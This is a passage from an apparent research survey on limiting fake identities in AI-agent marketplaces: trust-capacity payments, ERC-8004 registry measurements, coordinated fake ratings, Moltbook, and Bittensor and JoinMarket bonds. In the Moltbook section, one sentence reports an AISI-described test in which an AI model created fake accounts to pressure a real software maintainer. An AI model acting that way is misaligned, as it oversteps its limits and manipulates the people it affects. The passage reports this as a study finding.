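*AgentValve* adapts Bazaar, a 2011 system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces, to payments between AI agents. Each agent extends trust to others in fixed amounts of money, called capacities, rather than relying on a score that is the same for everyone. A client can pay a stranger only if a chain of trust links them with enough unused capacity at every step.

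Suppose a client trusts agent A for $50 and agent B for $30. A trusts an operator's agent M for $20, and B trusts M for $10. The operator then creates 10,000 fake translators and has M trust each of them for $1 million.

Every chain from the client to a fake includes the link from A to M or the one from B to M. Those two links are the cut between the honest agents and the operator, and together they can carry $30, so the client can't send more than $30 to all the fakes combined, however many there are and however much they claim to trust one another.

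If the client pays one of the fakes $25, the payment might take $20 of capacity through A and $5 through B. The contract checks that every link has room, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in a single transaction, so no other payment can use the same trust in the meantime. What happens next depends on the client's feedback:

| Trust | At the start | While the payment is pending | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
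|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client in A | $50 | $30 free, $20 reserved | $30 | $50 |
| Client in B | $30 | $25 free, $5 reserved | $25 | $30 |
| A in M | $20 | $0 free, $20 reserved | $0 | $20 |
| B in M | $10 | $5 free, $5 reserved | $5 | $10 |
| Client in the fake translator | none | none | none | $25 |
| Total across the cut | $30 | $30 | $5 | $55 |

Neutral feedback releases the reservation and creates no new trust. If the client gives no feedback before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat that as neutral feedback.

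The general proof uses the same reasoning. A payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one must cross the cut at least once, so it uses cut capacity at least equal to its value. Pending payments and any others the contract could still admit therefore can't total more than the cut's capacity.

AgentValve doesn't hold the payment in escrow, and a cheated client gets nothing back. But a client's negative feedback only withdraws trust, so nobody has to prove a breach or judge whether a translation was bad. The limit covers only payments, so ten thousand fakes can still fill a search page, although a client's software could hide every agent it has no way to pay.

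### Where the first trust comes from

A new network has no chains of trust, so AgentValve starts with a set of agents called TrustRoots and assumes they are honest. Whoever deploys the contract chooses the TrustRoots and sets how much trust each extends. A new client can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without having earned any trust, if the TrustRoot trusts the seller for that amount.

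A new seller can buy that trust by paying a nonrefundable fee. A TrustRoot's trust in the seller then grows by the same amount, as long as the TrustRoot's budget allows. This is a registration fee that scales with the money clients can put at risk. An operator who spends $100 gets $100 of trust, whether for one identity or spread over a hundred. The fee alone lets the operator steal at most $100, so the theft would at best recover the fee. An honest translator can start with $5 and take small jobs.

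If a TrustRoot offers a budget of $10,000 a month, an operator with $10,000 can buy all of it on the first day. This locks out honest newcomers until the budget renews, and the operator can try to recover the fee by cheating clients.

The TrustRoots are a more limited version of Douceur's trusted authority, since they don't have to know who anyone is or approve sellers one by one. But the proof assumes they are honest, and a careless or corrupt choice at the start exposes new clients to losses up to the amounts the TrustRoots extend.

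### Earning trust by honest work

A seller can earn trust more cheaply by satisfying clients, because each satisfied client's trust in the seller grows by the price of the job. A translator that completes 200 jobs at $5 each earns $1,000 and gains $1,000 of trust. If its model costs 1.25 cents per job, it spends $2.50 on inference. It can then take up to another $1,000 from those clients, or from others who trust it through them, and disappear.

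This limit is still useful to a client who deals with the translator directly, because the client can't lose more than it has already spent on work that satisfied it. But the operator profits from the very process of building up trust. Well-rated agents still face the temptation that Gatta and colleagues found, and AgentValve has no stake to offset it.

*AgentValve* states that its limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap losses over time. Positive feedback and new fees increase the cut. Some buyers also won't notice a bad translation before the deadline, so the contract will release the trust as if nothing had happened, and the seller can cheat again.

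### Buyers who destroy trust

Fake buyers can also attack the network. An operator could send a payment through a chain of honest agents to one of its own sellers, then leave negative feedback to destroy the trust along the chain. But the operator can enter the honest part of the network only through trust it created by paying honest agents, and the negative feedback uses up that trust too. A chain can have at most H links, and one of them must lead into the honest part, so for each dollar the operator has paid to honest agents, it can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents.

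In a constructed worst case with 16 links, the damage reached the limit of 15 to 1. On a network derived from real Ethereum payments, it averaged 3.6 to 1 with chains of up to eight links, because narrow links further along the chains restricted the attack.

The limit counts gross payments, so it overstates what the attack costs. *AgentValve* doesn't subtract refunds or the value of services the operator receives, such as $100 of translations bought from an honest agent.

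An operator can also block honest capacity without destroying any. It pays one of its own sellers through honest agents and gives no feedback, so the capacity stays reserved until the deadline. It can then repeat the payment. The money never leaves its control, so the main expense is gas. Shorter chains would limit the damage, but *AgentValve* leaves a full remedy to future work.

### The test with 10,000 identities

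For the main test, the developers chose five regions of the Ethereum network to serve as the attacker, measured the trust flowing into each, and attached up to 10,000 fake identities. They compared AgentValve with two rules that let clients spend in proportion to a seller's total number or total value of good reviews. With 10,000 fakes, the authorised spending rose to 10,000 times the original amount under both rules but didn't change under AgentValve.

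This confirms that the software follows the theorem. It provides little evidence of how well the protocol would withstand an operator, because the test held the trust flowing into each region fixed and placed every fake behind it, so the result would have been the same with ten million fakes. The two comparison rules are also easy to outperform, since neither has an upper limit.

The developers built the network from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026, treating each payment as a satisfied purchase. The resulting network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They removed payments from an address to itself, but an operator who moved money between two of its own addresses would still appear as two separate owners who trust each other.

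A chain of trust connected only 1.8 percent of ordered pairs of owners. Among connected pairs, 13 percent of test payments went through when the contract allowed one path of at most two links, and 50 percent when it allowed eight paths of up to ten links. Under any limits, 44 percent would have failed. Two owners picked at random would therefore have had less than a 1 percent chance of completing a payment without help from a TrustRoot. Longer chains let more payments through but also let a malicious buyer destroy more trust per dollar.

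A network this sparse is fragile. Removing the most important link cut off 12 percent of the connected pairs, and removing 50 links cut off half. In an artificial network of 2,048 agents with six links each, removing 5 percent of the links cut off less than 2 percent of the pairs. Artificial networks of that density also admitted nearly every payment once the contract allowed two paths of up to ten links. AgentValve may therefore suit a mature market much better than the current one.

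### What a payment costs

Searching the whole network on a blockchain would be too expensive, so a separate program finds the route and the contract only checks it. The client also submits a table of the amounts that the payment places on each link. The contract verifies the table and stores only a short fingerprint of it, and whoever settles the payment later submits the table again. This uses up to 41 percent less gas per payment than storing the amounts themselves.

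A payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, depending on the gas price, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. Feedback adds another 1 to 7 cents. In the Ethereum data, 87 percent of payments went to someone the sender had paid before, so most payments could end up using a single link. At the other extreme, a payment split over eight separate paths of eight links each costs between $0.67 and $3.35.

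For a translation that costs 1.25 cents in inference on a cheap model, even the simplest payment costs at least three times as much as the work. Honest agents pay this cost on every job, but they don't have to lock up any money.

### Attackers who follow instructions

In *AgentCity*'s unfinished experiment, the designers set the number of bad agents in advance. They make 15 percent of the agents adversarial from the start, and halfway through they add ten free riders and five agents that vote as a bloc. The results may show how much harm a given number of bad agents can do, but they can't show how many identities an operator would create if each one required a stake.

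The five voters also submit identical rankings, which *AgentCity* acknowledges is the easiest pattern to detect. An operator who knew about the detector would have its agents agree on one favourite and vary the rest of their rankings. The designers plan to test that variant as a side analysis, but a real operator could keep adjusting the rankings until the detector no longer flagged them.

Motives are just as hard to simulate. The attacker in the ticket simulation stops once the expected profit falls below zero, but a rival network might accept losing 20 tokens a round to make Fortytwo return bad answers, and someone else might do it out of boredom. Simulations also can't measure what return real attackers forgo when they lock money, or how many already have the hardware and idle coins. To learn how operators respond to a price, a live registry would have to change what it charges and compare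 the number of registrations before and after.

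## Measurements: registries where an identity is almost free

The ERC-8004 registry contracts charge nothing beyond gas, so measurements of these registries show how operators behave without a bond, and therefore which behaviour a bond would have to change. They can't show how operators would respond to a bond.

Xiong and colleagues collected the most detailed data. They recorded every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launches in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May, and downloaded the registration files. They counted 173,473 registrations.

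| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share registered in batches | 48.3 percent | 0.02 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Share owned by the top 1 percent of wallets | 58.5 percent | 12.1 percent | 54.9 percent |
| Share with no registration file | 53 percent | 9 percent | 37 percent |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3 percent | 4 percent | 15 percent |

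### Batches and large owners

A batch is a single transaction that registers several agents. On Ethereum, 446 batches created 15,607 agents, and the largest created 182. More than 13,000 agents appeared on the day the registry opened, but registrations soon fell to a low level.

Ownership of agents is very uneven on Ethereum and Base. Xiong and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.733 on Ethereum and 0.708 on Base. The coefficient is 0 if every wallet holds the same number of agents and approaches 1 if a single wallet holds them all.

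A wallet with thousands of agents may belong to an operator who isn't trying to disguise them. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to different addresses. The platform Olas keeps 605 identities in one contract, each linked to a separate service. Xiong and colleagues traced 9,726 registrations, 5.6 percent of the total, to seven platforms of this kind. The shared wallet is publicly visible, so an operator who wanted to pass the agents off as independent would be unlikely to register them this way.

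### Even ownership on BNB Smart Chain

BNB Smart Chain has almost no batches and a Gini coefficient of only 0.133. The coefficient measures how evenly agents are spread across wallets, and a new wallet is free, so the low value does not establish that the agents belong to tens of thousands of independent owners. An operator who creates a separate wallet for each of 10,000 agents pushes the coefficient towards 0, whereas keeping them all in one wallet would push it towards 1.

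The agents' descriptions are much less varied than their wallets. About 69,000 agents on BNB Smart Chain have a usable description, and two templates account for 85.2 percent of them. The more common template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is used by 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on this chain. On average, 41 agents share each distinct description on BNB Smart Chain, compared with about two on Ethereum and Base.

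Identical descriptions don't prove common ownership either. A trading app could register one agent for each customer, with the same description but the customer's own wallet. In a snapshot of Quicknode's explorer, two of the five newest agents on the chain were named "Ave.ai Trading Agent", which would fit this explanation. The other three had names like "Ethgiy0taxmpt", which look machine-generated.

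The difference may not matter much to a buyer. If one app runs all the agents that share a template, they will probably make the same trades and the same mistakes, even if each wallet belongs to a real customer. The buyer would be wrong to treat them as thousands of independent traders.

### Few entries lead to a service

The last row of the table helps show how much inference these identities need. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents have a valid registration file that declares a service. Including services declared in invalid files raises the total to about 14,000, which still leaves 92 percent of agents with no declared service. Some of the declared services may not work, since an agent didn't have to answer a request to be counted.

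Buyers can't hire the other 92 percent through the registry, so the comparison between inference and stake matters only for the 8 percent of agents that offer something.

Few of the empty entries are likely to become working agents later. When owners on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain added a file after registration, more than nine in ten did so within a day. Xiong and colleagues class only 0.9 percent of all registrations as genuine, meaning that the registration is fairly complete and the owner showed some activity after setup. This measure is rough because an agent can work for months without its owner using the registry.

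### The price of a good rating

The reputation contract's summary function returns a plain average of an agent's ratings. If ratings can't exceed 100, an agent with n ratings that average m needs

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up, to reach a threshold τ. A translation agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more to reach 90. With ten ratings that average 80, it needs ten.

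The median rated agent on each chain needs only one, at a median gas cost of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Depending on the chain, 68 to 88 percent of agents need five or fewer. These figures cover only ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, because reviewers also use the field for response times, revenue and yes-or-no answers.

The contract accepts ratings up to 10^38, positive or negative, so nothing limits them to 100 in practice. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

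Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, which a single extreme rating can't move. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as the honest reviewers have given. On Base, that raises the cost of manipulating the score of the agent with 1,552 ratings from a quarter of a cent to about $4.

Not much money depends on most of these scores yet. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. Even 70 cents is 259 times the cost of one rating. The researchers had to leave out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments through escrow, so the true amounts are probably higher.

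Hardly any reviewers offer evidence that they used the agent. The share of ratings that point to neither a payment nor a task is 98.7 percent on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and 100 percent on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues also found that, during the study, only 6.2 percent of Base reviewers had paid anyone in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, by the method that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used an agent for free or paid in another way, but their ratings don't show whether they did. *AgentValve* cites these weaknesses as a reason to limit payments instead of relying on a score.

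### The shared-first-funder test

A new wallet can't post a rating until somebody sends it money for gas. Xiong and colleagues use that first payment to look for reviewers who may belong together:

1. For each reviewer, find the address that first sent it the network's own currency.
2. Ignore the link if that address is a smart contract.
3. If the funder is also a reviewer, find out who funded it, and continue back to the start of the chain. If A funded B and B funded C, both B and C belong to A's group.
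4. Treat the same address on different networks as one. If A funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, put both in the same group.
5. Flag reviewers who share a group.

The test flags 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so its figure represents about 45 wallets.

Some of these reviewers may be unrelated. If a thousand people buy ether on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the exchange sends it from one or a few large wallets, so they appear to share a funder. The second step doesn't remove these exchange wallets because they are often ordinary wallets, not smart contracts. Xiong and colleagues describe no separate filter for exchanges. Matching addresses across networks could increase the error, because an exchange may use the same address on several of them.

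Their payment data also give some reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings included a supposed proof of payment, and the test flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs mean little, since anyone can fill in the field. But 669 of the 770 cite the reference number of a real payment, nearly always into an agent marketplace's escrow, so at least 612 ratings were both flagged and linked to a real payment. Operators may have hired their own agents and got most of the money back, or copied the numbers from strangers' payments. The reviewers may also have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace or an exchange had funded.

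The test also misses some operators. One operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets on Base. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never sent another transaction. The test's second step ignores these links, although Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing who had called the contract. An operator who expected such a test could also fund each wallet from a different source. Most had no reason to do this, because nobody was penalising reviewers who shared a funder.

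### What the flagged reviewers wrote

Shared funding is stronger evidence of coordination when the funded accounts also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. They posted 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73 percent of their scores were exactly 70. Unrelated customers of an exchange are unlikely to behave this way. At the median price, the full set of ratings cost about $92 in gas.

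Those scores of 70 seem poorly suited to promoting an agent. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, the agents on BNB Smart Chain that still had a score gained a median of 9.1 points, while the change on Base was close to zero. The flagged ratings raised agents' scores only on Ethereum, by a median of 11 points. One group of nine Ethereum reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89 percent of the scores were 100.

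A group that gives scores of 70 might be an automated rating service that uses several wallets to post faster. The wallets would then be Sybil identities only if the service presented them as separate reviewers. Either way, a simple average misleads buyers because it counts one operator's opinion twenty times.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
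| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5 percent | 59.2 percent | 90.6 percent |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4 percent | 96.3 percent | 92.6 percent |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8 percent | 77.9 percent | 86.8 percent |

On Base and BNB Smart Chain, removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents with no score. Any false alarm in the funding test inflates the share of agents left without a score. Still, requiring evidence of a payment or a task would remove more ratings, and that result doesn't depend on who funded whom.

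Flagged reviewers chose their targets differently on each chain. On Ethereum, they had rated 81 percent of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, but only 9 percent of those with no file. They seem to have concentrated on agents that somebody might hire. On Base, they had rated 94 percent of the agents with a service and 98.5 percent of those with no file. The registry gives no name for agents without a file and no address at which to hire them, so whoever wrote the ratings on Base was probably working through the list automatically.

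At the median gas prices, all 143,000 or so flagged ratings on the three chains would have cost about $500.

A rating costs about twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base because gas is more expensive, and Base has forty times as many ratings. Xiong and colleagues suggest that higher transaction costs may also have slowed registrations on Ethereum, but they don't claim that price was the cause, because the chains differ in other ways, such as their support for x402. Even if it was, the charges differ by only five cents and are nonrefundable, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a refundable bond of $100 would deter fake identities.

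### Other counts of the same registries

Smaller studies of Ethereum also found that most entries are idle. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, using records up to 9 April from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026). Only 394 wallets owned all of these agents, and the largest held 779. Only 67 agents declared a service. Of the 628 agents with ratings, only 18 had ratings from more than one reviewer, so an agent's average score usually reflected one reviewer's opinion. A single reviewer had written 65.8 percent of all the ratings.

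OB-David counted 34,019 agents on Ethereum as of 9 June in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and described about 95 percent of them as zombies, meaning inactive or barely used. About 2 percent of the agents registered in batches were active, compared with 6 percent of the rest. Batch registration is still a poor filter for inactive agents, because excluding every batch would also exclude a third of the active ones. OB-David classed 20,678 agents as batch-registered, 5,000 more than Xiong and colleagues found four weeks earlier. Fewer than 2,000 agents had joined in between, so the two counts must use different definitions of a batch.

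*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 networks in August, 238,206 of them on BNB Smart Chain. But its totals for Ethereum and Base, and its number of ratings on BNB Smart Chain, are lower than those from May. Registrations and ratings stay on the ledger, so these totals should only rise. The counts come from a public interface instead of the ledger itself, and that interface probably leaves some records out.

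Each registry numbers its agents in order, so the serial numbers of new agents provide a simpler check. Quicknode's explorer later showed agent number 357,491 on BNB Smart Chain and 95,658 on Base, while Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Agents on Ethereum Mainnet* listed 34,808 agents. The total for the three networks was about 488,000, 2.8 times the number in May. The number of agents had grown fourfold on BNB Smart Chain and by less than a tenth on Ethereum. The October figure of 941,317 in ASPERN's overview covers more networks.

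Networks advertise these totals, but the totals do not measure how many agents people use. In April, BNB Chain (2026) cited its registrations when it declared itself the leading network for AI agents. Idle entries raise these totals, so a network that wants a high total has little reason to require a bond.

Jin and colleagues found a little more activity in the payments. Over 30 days, x402 services on Base settled 11.64 million payments, averaging 5.5 cents each. They also found that 88 percent of identities on Celo, a smaller network, listed a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol, compared with 1.5 percent on BNB Smart Chain. Yet only 76 of 188 sampled Celo wallets had sent a transaction in the first seven months of 2026. These figures don't show how many of the tools are used, because a tool can work without its wallet sending anything and a template can declare a tool that nobody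 uses.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, charged no gas fee for registration. Within days, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found a misconfigured database that was open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents "with a simple loop", because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. It also didn't check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script.

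The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner doesn't mean that a typical owner had 88. An agent could join without being linked to a human (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026), so many of the 1.5 million may have had no owner on record. A few automated registration loops could also account for most of the total. If one person had registered a million agents, the other owners would have averaged about 29 each.

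Most of the accounts never posted or commented. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that 184,909 agents had done so by 6 October, about 12 percent of the 1.5 million. By then the site had displayed a total of more than 2.8 million accounts, which would make the share less than 7 percent. Nearly all the active agents arrived early. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 by 29 March, and by autumn only a few dozen new active agents appeared each day.

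An operator can keep a million silent accounts for free. A bond of $1 per account would have tied up $1 million, costing about $4,100 a month in forgone interest at 5 percent. That might have deterred someone who registered accounts in a loop for fun, but a simple limit on registrations would have done so without making honest users post a bond.

An operator may not even have to write the loop that creates fake identities. In a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

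### A counterfactual: $10 per identity on BNB Smart Chain

The registry on BNB Smart Chain has never required a bond. If it had required $10 per identity, refundable at any time, and operators had still registered the same 90,145 agents, they would have locked up about $901,000. At 5 percent a year, they would have forgone about $3,700 a month in returns, or 4.1 cents per identity.

A refundable deposit of $10 per agent would probably have kept many registrants away. Someone who registers an agent in case it becomes useful may not want to tie up $10. The wallet that received 3,200 agents, the largest such case that Xiong and colleagues list on the chain, would have needed $32,000. If a single operator was behind both of the common templates, it would have needed about $590,000, although the interest on that sum would have been only $2,400 a month. For operators with little cash, raising the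 deposit would have been a bigger obstacle than losing the interest.

But if the templates came from an app with 59,000 customers, each customer would have had to post a $10 bond. Many would have declined, and the registry would have become much shorter without losing any Sybil identities. Nobody could have told from the number of registrations alone which of these had happened.

The bond would have done little to deter someone who had a use for the identities. Eighteen fake translation agents would have tied up $180 and cost 74 cents a month in interest, so an operator who expected to make $50 from crowding the list would have gone ahead. If a service had given every new identity ten free translations at 1.25 cents each, they would have been worth 12.5 cents, three times the monthly interest on that identity's bond. Without an exit delay, whitewashing would have cost no more than before.

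A contract could have confiscated bonds without a judge for one fault, leaving the registration file's address empty. About 9 percent of the identities would have been at risk, but their operators could have avoided the penalty by storing a few lines of standard text in the token, as 81 percent of agents on the chain already do.

Honest agents now earn so little that even small bonds would matter to them. The median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received 70 cents. If it had been registered for all 100 days of the study, interest on a $10 bond would have cost it 14 cents, and interest on a $100 bond would have cost $1.37, about twice its revenue.

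A bond on registration would not have stopped the fake ratings, because reviewers don't have to register. Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive, for instance with a stake that a reviewer can lose in a dispute. A flat bond of $10 per reviewer would be too small to do this. It would have locked up $760 across all 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain. The 20 reviewers who shared a funder, and who wrote three quarters of the chain's ratings, would together have given up 82 cents a month in interest.

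## Measurements: networks that charge or lock money for each identity

Registrations under ERC-8004 show how operators behave when an identity costs almost nothing. Three other networks use money to limit identities. Bittensor, a network of AI services, burns a fee for each identity. JoinMarket, where Bitcoin users pay one another for privacy, gives more business to identities with more money locked behind them. Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain, has a reward rule that can favour operators who commit their own stake. Olas also requires operators to post a bond for each agent instance, but is excluded here for lack of figures on slashed bonds and active services.

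### Places on Bittensor

Bittensor pays people to run AI models. It consists of subnets, each a market for one service, such as translation or storage. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network rewards both in newly created TAO, its currency. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, when one TAO was worth about $345.

An identity on Bittensor is a key that holds a place on a subnet. Most subnets have 256 places. According to Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor*, validators can take up to 64 of them, which leaves at least 192 for miners. At 256 places each, 128 subnets have room for 32,768 identities, about a third as many as BNB Smart Chain's registry had in May.

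A miner gets a place by burning a fee. Bittensor's *Mining* guide gives these default rules, which a subnet can change:

- Each registration multiplies the next fee by 1.26.
- The fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.
- It can't fall below 0.0005 TAO or rise above 100 TAO (17 cents and $34,500 at the March price).
- On a full subnet, each new registration evicts the participant that earns least. Newcomers are normally safe for 4,096 blocks, or 13.7 hours.

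Each registration multiplies the fee by 1.26, so three almost exactly double it. The fee therefore holds steady at three registrations every 72 minutes, or 60 a day, and rises only when registrations come faster than that. Suppose the fee starts at 0.1 TAO, nobody else registers, and an operator wants eighteen places.

| | All at once | One every 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | a few minutes | 6.8 hours |
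| Fee for the last place | 5.1 TAO | 0.1 TAO |
| Total | 24.3 TAO (about $8,400) | 1.8 TAO (about $620) |

The rising fee makes a rush expensive but hardly affects an operator who can wait seven hours.

A fee that rises with registrations has one advantage over a flat bond, which is that it tends to follow the value of a place without anyone having to estimate that value. If a place earns more than the fee, newcomers keep registering and push the fee up, though honest newcomers have to pay it too.

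A one-off fee costs less per month the longer an owner keeps an identity, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026). Eviction limits this effect, because an identity that earns little soon loses its place and its owner has to pay again. Once a subnet is full, an operator can't leave idle entries there for months, as many do under ERC-8004. Each place needs a working service that earns more than the weakest rival, so running costs matter more than they do for an empty listing.

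But eviction removes low earners, so copies that earn enough can stay. If one good model answers under eighteen keys and the validators score each key separately, all eighteen keys may keep their places.

### Turnover among wallets

For *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected daily records of every participant from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They found 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets. Of these wallets, 106,839 had been miners and 37,642 had been validators; some had been both.

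The data contain 6.66 million daily records, or about 55 per wallet. The average wallet therefore held a place for less than two months, and for even less time if it was on several subnets at once. Most identities that paid the fee were short-lived. The records can't show whether new people kept arriving or the same miners kept returning under new wallets.

Public evidence on operators with several places is just as limited. Taostats' *Subnet Distribution Data* groups places by owner key. On subnet 0, the root network of leading validators, it lists 62 owner keys, one of which holds three places. But one operator may own several of these keys, as with wallets under ERC-8004. These places also belong to validators, while an operator running copies of a model would fill miners' places.

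Stake is far more concentrated than places are. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and earned 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake. Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, so a rich validator does not need to pose as several.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the number of wallets needed for a majority. But an owner above the cap could move the excess to new wallets and regain the lost influence, so the cap would reward splitting stake, as a square-root rule does. Their test doesn't account for this because it counts wallets and assumes the number of wallets stays fixed.

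They also conclude that stake largely determines what miners earn. Miners' rewards had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stakes in most subnets, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their quality scores. However, Bittensor pays miners by adding stake to their keys, so miners who earn a lot accumulate stake. This would produce a correlation even if stake had no effect on earnings.

These data also don't show how many identities the fee deterred, since there is no otherwise identical network without a fee. Comparing days with high and low fees wouldn't show this either, because registrations raise the fee and a higher fee discourages registrations.

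The fee in dollars also changes even when the rules stay the same. TAO's total market value was about $2.12 billion when Lui and Sun wrote and $3.4 billion in March 2026. New coins account for part of the increase, but the same fee in TAO had become considerably more expensive in dollars. A fall in registrations over that period might be due to TAO's price, the rewards on offer or the arrival of better miners.

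### A bond that only earnings release

Bittensor now lets subnets replace part of the burn with a bond, as described in its *Registration collateral*. A subnet chooses a share p of the entry price, up to 95 percent, to lock on the miner's key. The network releases k units of the bond for each unit the miner earns in rewards, and the subnet also chooses k. The miner can't recover the bond just by leaving.

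An ordinary $100 bond costs about 41 cents a month in forgone interest. Under Bittensor's rule, the owner of an identity that never earns anything loses the use of the whole amount indefinitely. Unlike slashing, this doesn't require anyone to prove that the identity was fake.

The rule also makes whitewashing more expensive. A miner who returns under the same key gets credit for whatever is still locked and may pay only the burned share, while getting a clean record means paying the full entry price again for a new key. This works only if validators keep a key's record after the key loses its place.

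Bittensor illustrates the bond with a subnet that rewards trading signals. One miner takes hidden risks that make its record look excellent for months. It collects 80 TAO in rewards before its strategy collapses, then starts again under another key. With a burn of 10 TAO, it makes 70 TAO each time. According to the guide, cheating becomes unprofitable if the subnet burns only 1 TAO and locks the other 9, with k set to 0.2.

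The numbers in the example don't support this. Rewards of 80 TAO allow the release of up to 16 TAO, more than the 9 TAO locked in the bond. If the token's price stays the same, the cheater gets the whole bond back and makes 79 TAO, 9 TAO more than under the burn.

At the same entry price, a bond can't cost a cheat more than a burn, since a burn returns nothing. But with a bond, a subnet can charge a much higher price and still cost successful honest miners less in the end. The table assumes a constant token price and leaves out interest.

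| Entry price | Burned | Locked | Cheat's profit after earning 80 TAO | Cost to an honest miner who earns back the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TAO, all burned | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| 10 TAO, 90 percent locked | 1 | 9 | 79 | 1 |
| 80 TAO, all burned | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 96 TAO, 90 percent locked | 9.6 | 86.4 | 0 | 9.6 |

The scheme in the last row deters the cheat as well as a burn of 80 TAO does, and it costs an established miner about an eighth as much. But a newcomer needs 96 TAO at the start, about $33,000 at the March price, and has to earn 432 TAO to recover the whole bond.

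The bond also exposes its owner to changes in the token's price. Bittensor holds the bond in the subnet's own token, alpha. In an example from Taostats' *Miner registration collateral*, a miner locks 1.9 TAO as 19 alpha, which are worth 0.95 TAO if alpha's price halves. That loss is ten times a year's interest on 1.9 TAO at 5 percent. Forgone interest may therefore be a small part of the cost of a bond in a volatile token. An operator who already wanted to own the token wouldn't count this risk as a cost of registering.

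Validators enforce the rule by refusing to score a miner they consider dishonest, so the miner earns nothing and the bond stays frozen. Validators can act on suspicion and reverse the decision later, without having to prove a breach to a contract. But the decision depends on stake, and a few wallets held most of the stake in the subnets that Lui and Sun studied. Nobody receives the frozen money, which removes one reason for false accusations, though a validator who also mines could still gain by driving out a rival. As with slashing, freezing one key does not affect the operator's other keys.

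The feature is live on the main network but off by default, according to Taostats, and each subnet's owner decides whether to use it. Researchers could eventually compare subnets with and without a bond, but the comparison would be imperfect because owners with the worst Sybil problems may turn the feature on first. Data on registrations and evictions before and after a subnet turns it on would help, particularly if the total entry price stayed the same.

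### Locked bitcoin in JoinMarket

JoinMarket addresses a narrower problem. Anyone can follow payments on Bitcoin's public ledger, so users who want privacy combine their coins in one transaction with equal outputs. An observer then can't tell which output belongs to whom. Users called makers keep coins available for these transactions, and takers pay them a fee to join.

If one operator runs all the makers in a transaction, it can identify the taker's coins by elimination. A single independent maker prevents this, so the operator has to fill every place, much like someone trying to crowd honest translators off a list.

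Makers already needed bitcoins to take part, but they kept the coins. When Belcher proposed the bonds, he cited a 2016 estimate by Möser and Böhme that an attacker with $32,000 would succeed 90 percent of the time and could recover the money afterwards. He thought the amount needed might have doubled or tripled by 2019. Adam Gibson, another participant in the discussion, questioned the low figure.

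A maker can now lock bitcoins until a set date, and takers favour makers with more valuable bonds when they choose at random. In the original proposal, a bond of V bitcoins locked for T years has the weight

(V × (e^(rT) − 1))²

where r is the yearly interest rate. The expression inside the outer brackets is the interest that the coins could have earned. The rule therefore measures a bond by what it costs the owner instead of by its size. A maker can also burn V bitcoins for a weight of V². At an interest rate of 0.1 percent, locking 100 bitcoins for a year counts the same as burning 0.1 bitcoin.

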